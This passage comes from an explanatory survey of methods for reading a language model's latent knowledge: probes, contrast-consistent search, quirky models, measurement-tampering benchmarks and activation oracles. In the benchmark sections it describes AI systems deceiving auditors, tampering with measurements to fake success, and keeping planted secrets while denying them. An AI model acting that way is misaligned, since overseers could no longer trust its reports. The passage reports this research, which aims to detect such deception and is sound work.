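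A probe trained on human labels is a kind of reporter, so it has the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the labelled statements have to be settled facts, and that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements, such as being true and easy to verify online, or being true and believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, they tested probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

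Researchers can easily add negations to a dataset, but adding true statements that no informed person accepts is much harder, because someone would have to know which statements those were.

### Contrast-consistent search

Labels might be unnecessary if truth has a structure that a probe can look for. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method based on this idea. CCS uses the fact that the answer to a clear question cannot be both yes and no.

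For the question "Are cats mammals?", CCS writes one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No", and records the model's activations for each. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, the probe might simply detect which word came last. The probe gives a probability p⁺ that the "Yes" text is true and a probability p⁻ that the "No" text is true. Training adjusts the probe to lower the average, over all questions, of

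loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when at least one probability is 0. The table shows the loss calculation for "Cats are mammals" and its negation.

| p⁺ (cats are mammals) | p⁻ (cats are not mammals) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
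| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Both terms are necessary because without the confidence term, a probe could output 0.5 for everything, and without the consistency term, it could classify every statement as false. The last two rows have the same loss although they differ about cats, so the loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They also suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the "true" end without labels.

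Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to its activations stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA's knowledge seems to have survived while its answers got worse. The unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of the mistakes, because the model behaved much the same when the added answers were correct.

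CCS also worked when trained on one task and tested on another. A probe trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% across tasks, which suggests that the models represent something like truth in a similar way in different subjects. But a representation of what people generally accept would also carry over between subjects.

### Other features that fit

The argument for CCS was that few features of a model other than truth would be so consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every other question. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. Yet this probe answers "yes"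 to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are dogs reptiles?"

A further theorem shows that, after a small correction to make the loss symmetrical, replacing a probe's probabilities with one minus themselves on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. This holds for any probe. True answers therefore score no better on consistency than an arbitrary pattern of answers. The theorems do not show that a simple probe can express every such pattern, or that training would find it. Which feature training finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations.

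Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews that a probe had to classify as positive or negative. They randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes had instead learned to identify the added word perfectly. In another test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's actual sentiment poorly.

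In a subtler test, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion of the text to be classified. It showed her sorting texts by topic and explained that she always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answers for new texts about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers.

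Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated her opinion, for example, a probe could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the text. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the model's internals still contained information about the right answer.

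Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency tests to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be consistent. Burns had argued that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because language models can represent very many features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the subtraction step in CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

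Internal coherence maximisation, which Jiaxin Wen and others proposed in 2025, requires much more consistency than that between a statement and its negation. It searches for a set of labels that rarely contradict one another, where the model can predict each label from the others, and then trains the model on them. These requirements would exclude many arbitrary patterns, but labels that match one well-informed person's beliefs could still meet them.

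### Models trained to make mistakes

To test whether a probe can recover the right answer when a model gives a wrong one, researchers need a model that still represents the right answer internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 31 + 42 = 73 and accepts 31 + 42 = 83.

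The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and what the model will output are the same on Alice's questions, so a probe could learn either, but they differ on Bob's. The researchers scored each probe by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

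In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53 on these, and a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87 on hers. The best probe trained on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than its training questions. More capable models also gave better results, which is encouraging for using probes on stronger systems.

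Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to say. CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This is disappointing because the main attraction of CCS is that it can learn from questions nobody can label. The probes also became less reliable when Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts. On one model, probes recovered an average of 63% of the gap with a fixed wording, but 41% when the wording varied.

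Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when the model had stopped tracking the truth, without working out the right answer. They recorded how the probes at every layer responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new response was from the usual pattern. The best version ranked one of Bob's hard questions as more unusual than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. Developers using such a detector would have to decide how unusual a response must be to raise an alarm, and some alarms could be false, because a hard question can look unusual even when the model answers it honestly.

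### Detecting tampered measurements

In the quirky models, a name in the prompt triggers the mistakes. The SmartVault has no such signal, since a plan that fools the camera looks to people like one that protects the diamond. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets built with this difficulty in mind. Each has a trusted part, where all the measurements are correct, and an untrusted part, where they may all wrongly indicate success. Developers know which part an example comes from, but not which of the successes in the untrusted part are fake.

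One dataset represents the SmartVault as short Python programs. A list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, then a protector and a robber each run code. The three measurements are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake success, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code forces the shine reading and the description to match a diamond's. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake successes and 40% are real ones.

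The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, as the SmartVault's predictor learns to forecast the video. They then tried to extract a score from the model that would separate real successes from fake ones. One method trains a probe to recognise cases where the measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that tampering has affected only some of the measurements, so the probe might learn signs of tampering that are also present when all of them are affected.

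On the Python vault, four methods did better than simple baselines such as training only on the trusted examples. Another dataset consisted of stories about AI systems that have to earn a certain profit but sometimes plan to deceive the auditor instead. On these stories, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect, although a model trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. Some probes trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance because they had learned a pattern that fitted every trusted example but tended to give the wrong answer on the untrusted ones.

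The most realistic dataset involved judging whether a program that passed all its tests was correct, which is much like the engineer's task. None of the new methods clearly beat the simple baselines on this dataset. This is only weak evidence about whether the idea can work, because the models were also poor at predicting the test results. A model that can't predict which tests a program will pass probably has little knowledge of the program's faults for a probe to find.

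### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. Such a model is close to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted.

To question a model, the researchers run it on a prompt and record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle, a separately trained copy of the same model, a prompt with a placeholder for each recorded activation vector, followed by a question. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own processing, they replace the oracle's activation vector h with

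h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where v is the recorded vector and the double bars mean its length. The scaling makes the inserted vector as long as the one it joins, so the oracle can handle vectors from different layers.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. Training an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters took 90 hours of processor time, which is little by the field's standards.

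The main tests used models trained to keep secrets. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word never appeared in the model's training examples or prompt. Methods that used only the model's answers and methods that read its internals both recovered the word. The same group also made a larger set of models that added two other kinds of secret. Some had learned to treat the user as a man or a woman and to deny knowing which, while others followed a coded instruction that they would not reveal.

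The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. For the coded instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. Those earlier methods sometimes needed several steps designed for each task, whereas Karvonen and colleagues asked the oracle one question. On one of the three kinds of secret, though, the oracle did worse than a method that didn't use the model's internals. That method made the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting with words such as "The secret is". An oracle can also give a confident answer when it is guessing, because it wasn't trained to express doubt.

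An oracle may also answer correctly without reading any beliefs. It could reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text, a shortcut called text inversion. It would then be a human simulator, because it would use only evidence that people already have. Testing the oracle on secrets that are absent from the text helps to rule this out, as does teaching a model facts about 100 invented people and then showing it only a name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

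These scores show that the oracles sometimes read information that is not in the prompt, but they are too low for anyone to rely on the oracles' answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate. It also describes faults in the standard training data and suggests partial remedies, such as using activations from several layers at once. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better training task that needs no human labels, if someone can find one.

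### What would make a feature a belief

Even if a probe gives accurate answers, the feature it reads may not be something the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The feature is usually right about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well.
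- **Coherence.** It treats a statement and its negation as opposites, gives the same answer when someone rephrases a sentence, and works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading it works in different subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it, along with other information, to decide what to output.

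The evidence is mixed on whether models represent truth uniformly across subjects. CCS carried over between tasks, but Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark in which the direction of truth differed even between positive and negative statements about cities. A model might represent truth piecemeal, without a single feature that means "true". Researchers could then find it hard to know where to look when they ask about a new subject.

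Use is the hardest standard to test because nobody fully understands how a language model produces its output, but researchers can alter a feature and see what changes. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers change its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the feature. The test does not require the model to be honest, since a deceptive model also does better if its beliefs are true.

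A feature that represents "believed by most Westerners" can be accurate and coherent, and may also be uniform. This kind of feature might even pass a test of use. In a model that imitates the engineer, for example, the feature that controls the label represents what the engineer will write, so altering it would change the output. To find the model's own estimate of whether code works, researchers would have to look at a task where the engineer's opinion makes no difference, such as predicting what a program will do when it runs.

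Researchers can also test from a model's outputs alone whether it uses a belief. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare the probabilities models state with the decisions they make. They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, what it would do for the patient. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about whether the patient has the disease, then adding the model's decision should not improve a prediction already based on that probability.

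Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 60 of them have it, as the stated probability implies. The model chooses to treat 100 of the patients, and 45 of those are ill, compared with 15 of the other 100. Its decisions therefore contain information that its stated probability left out. This conclusion holds for a wide range of imperfectly rational decision-makers, whatever outcomes they prefer. Checking for left-out information is not enough, because a model that reported random numbers and acted at random would pass, as its decisions would contain no information about who is ill. A model's decisions should therefore also shift in a consistent way as its stated probability rises.

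In four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions revealed information missing from their stated probabilities, though the difference was small for the strongest models. This gives some support for taking those models' explanations at face value, at least in ordinary tasks. The same test could expose a human simulator in the SmartVault. If the simulator reported a 99.4% chance that the diamond was safe whether or not it was there, while the vault acted differently in the two cases, the vault's actions would predict theft better than the reports. But the test would require someone to know in which cases the diamond was gone, as Yamin's team knew which patients were ill.

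### Whose belief the probe has found

A strong model represents both what is true and what people believe, and correct labels are consistent with both. To tell which one a method has found, researchers need cases where the truth and a rival feature differ, and they must know the truth in those cases.

| Experiment | Rival to the truth | What the method found |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues, film reviews | Alice's opinion | Unsupervised probes followed Alice |
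| Mallen and colleagues, hard questions | The mistake the model had learned to make | The best probe recovered 75% of the gap |
| Roger and colleagues, Python vault | Measurements that all indicate success | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Karvonen and colleagues, Taboo | What the model is willing to say | The oracle named the word 21% of the time |

The quirky models are the best evidence that a probe trained on easy, correct labels can ignore a model's false output. An informed person knows that 31 + 42 is 73, though, so experiments on these models do not distinguish the truth from what an informed person would say. Neither do the weak-to-strong experiments or the other experiments in the table.

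Researchers plant knowledge in this way because it gives them a model whose knowledge and output are known to differ. The results apply to knowledge that no human has only to the extent that the two cases are similar. Mallen and colleagues made only small changes to most of their models, which could have left an older representation of the right answer intact even as the models learned to give the wrong one. When they adjusted all the parameters instead, the share of the gap that probes recovered fell slightly, from 56% to 53% on average. Karvonen and colleagues caution that their secret-keeping models differ from ordinary ones in only a few ways, whereas realistic training changes a model in many ways at once.

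Planted secrets are also easy to put into words. The Taboo words were ordinary ones such as "gold" and "moon", and the researchers knew what to ask for. If a vault's AI system fooled the camera using a fact about transistors that nobody had discovered, its representation of that fact might not match any human word. It would still make sense to ask whether the diamond was in the vault, but the system might never have worked out the answer in that form. Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model actively evaluates whether its input is true, and that it is unclear when models do this.

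As with Scientist AI, a closer test would use cases where experts were once confidently wrong. Researchers could train a probe on the labels those experts would have given in other cases, then check whether its output matches the instrument readings or the experts' beliefs where they disagree. The researchers would know the right answers only because people had since corrected the mistake, but the test would separate the truth from what the labellers believed.

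Mallen and colleagues point out that a method of reading internals can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the engineer misses 10% of faulty programs and a probe misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, only 2% of faulty programs get past both. If the probe has instead learned to read the model's estimate of what the engineer would say, it misses everything the engineer misses, and 10% still get past both.
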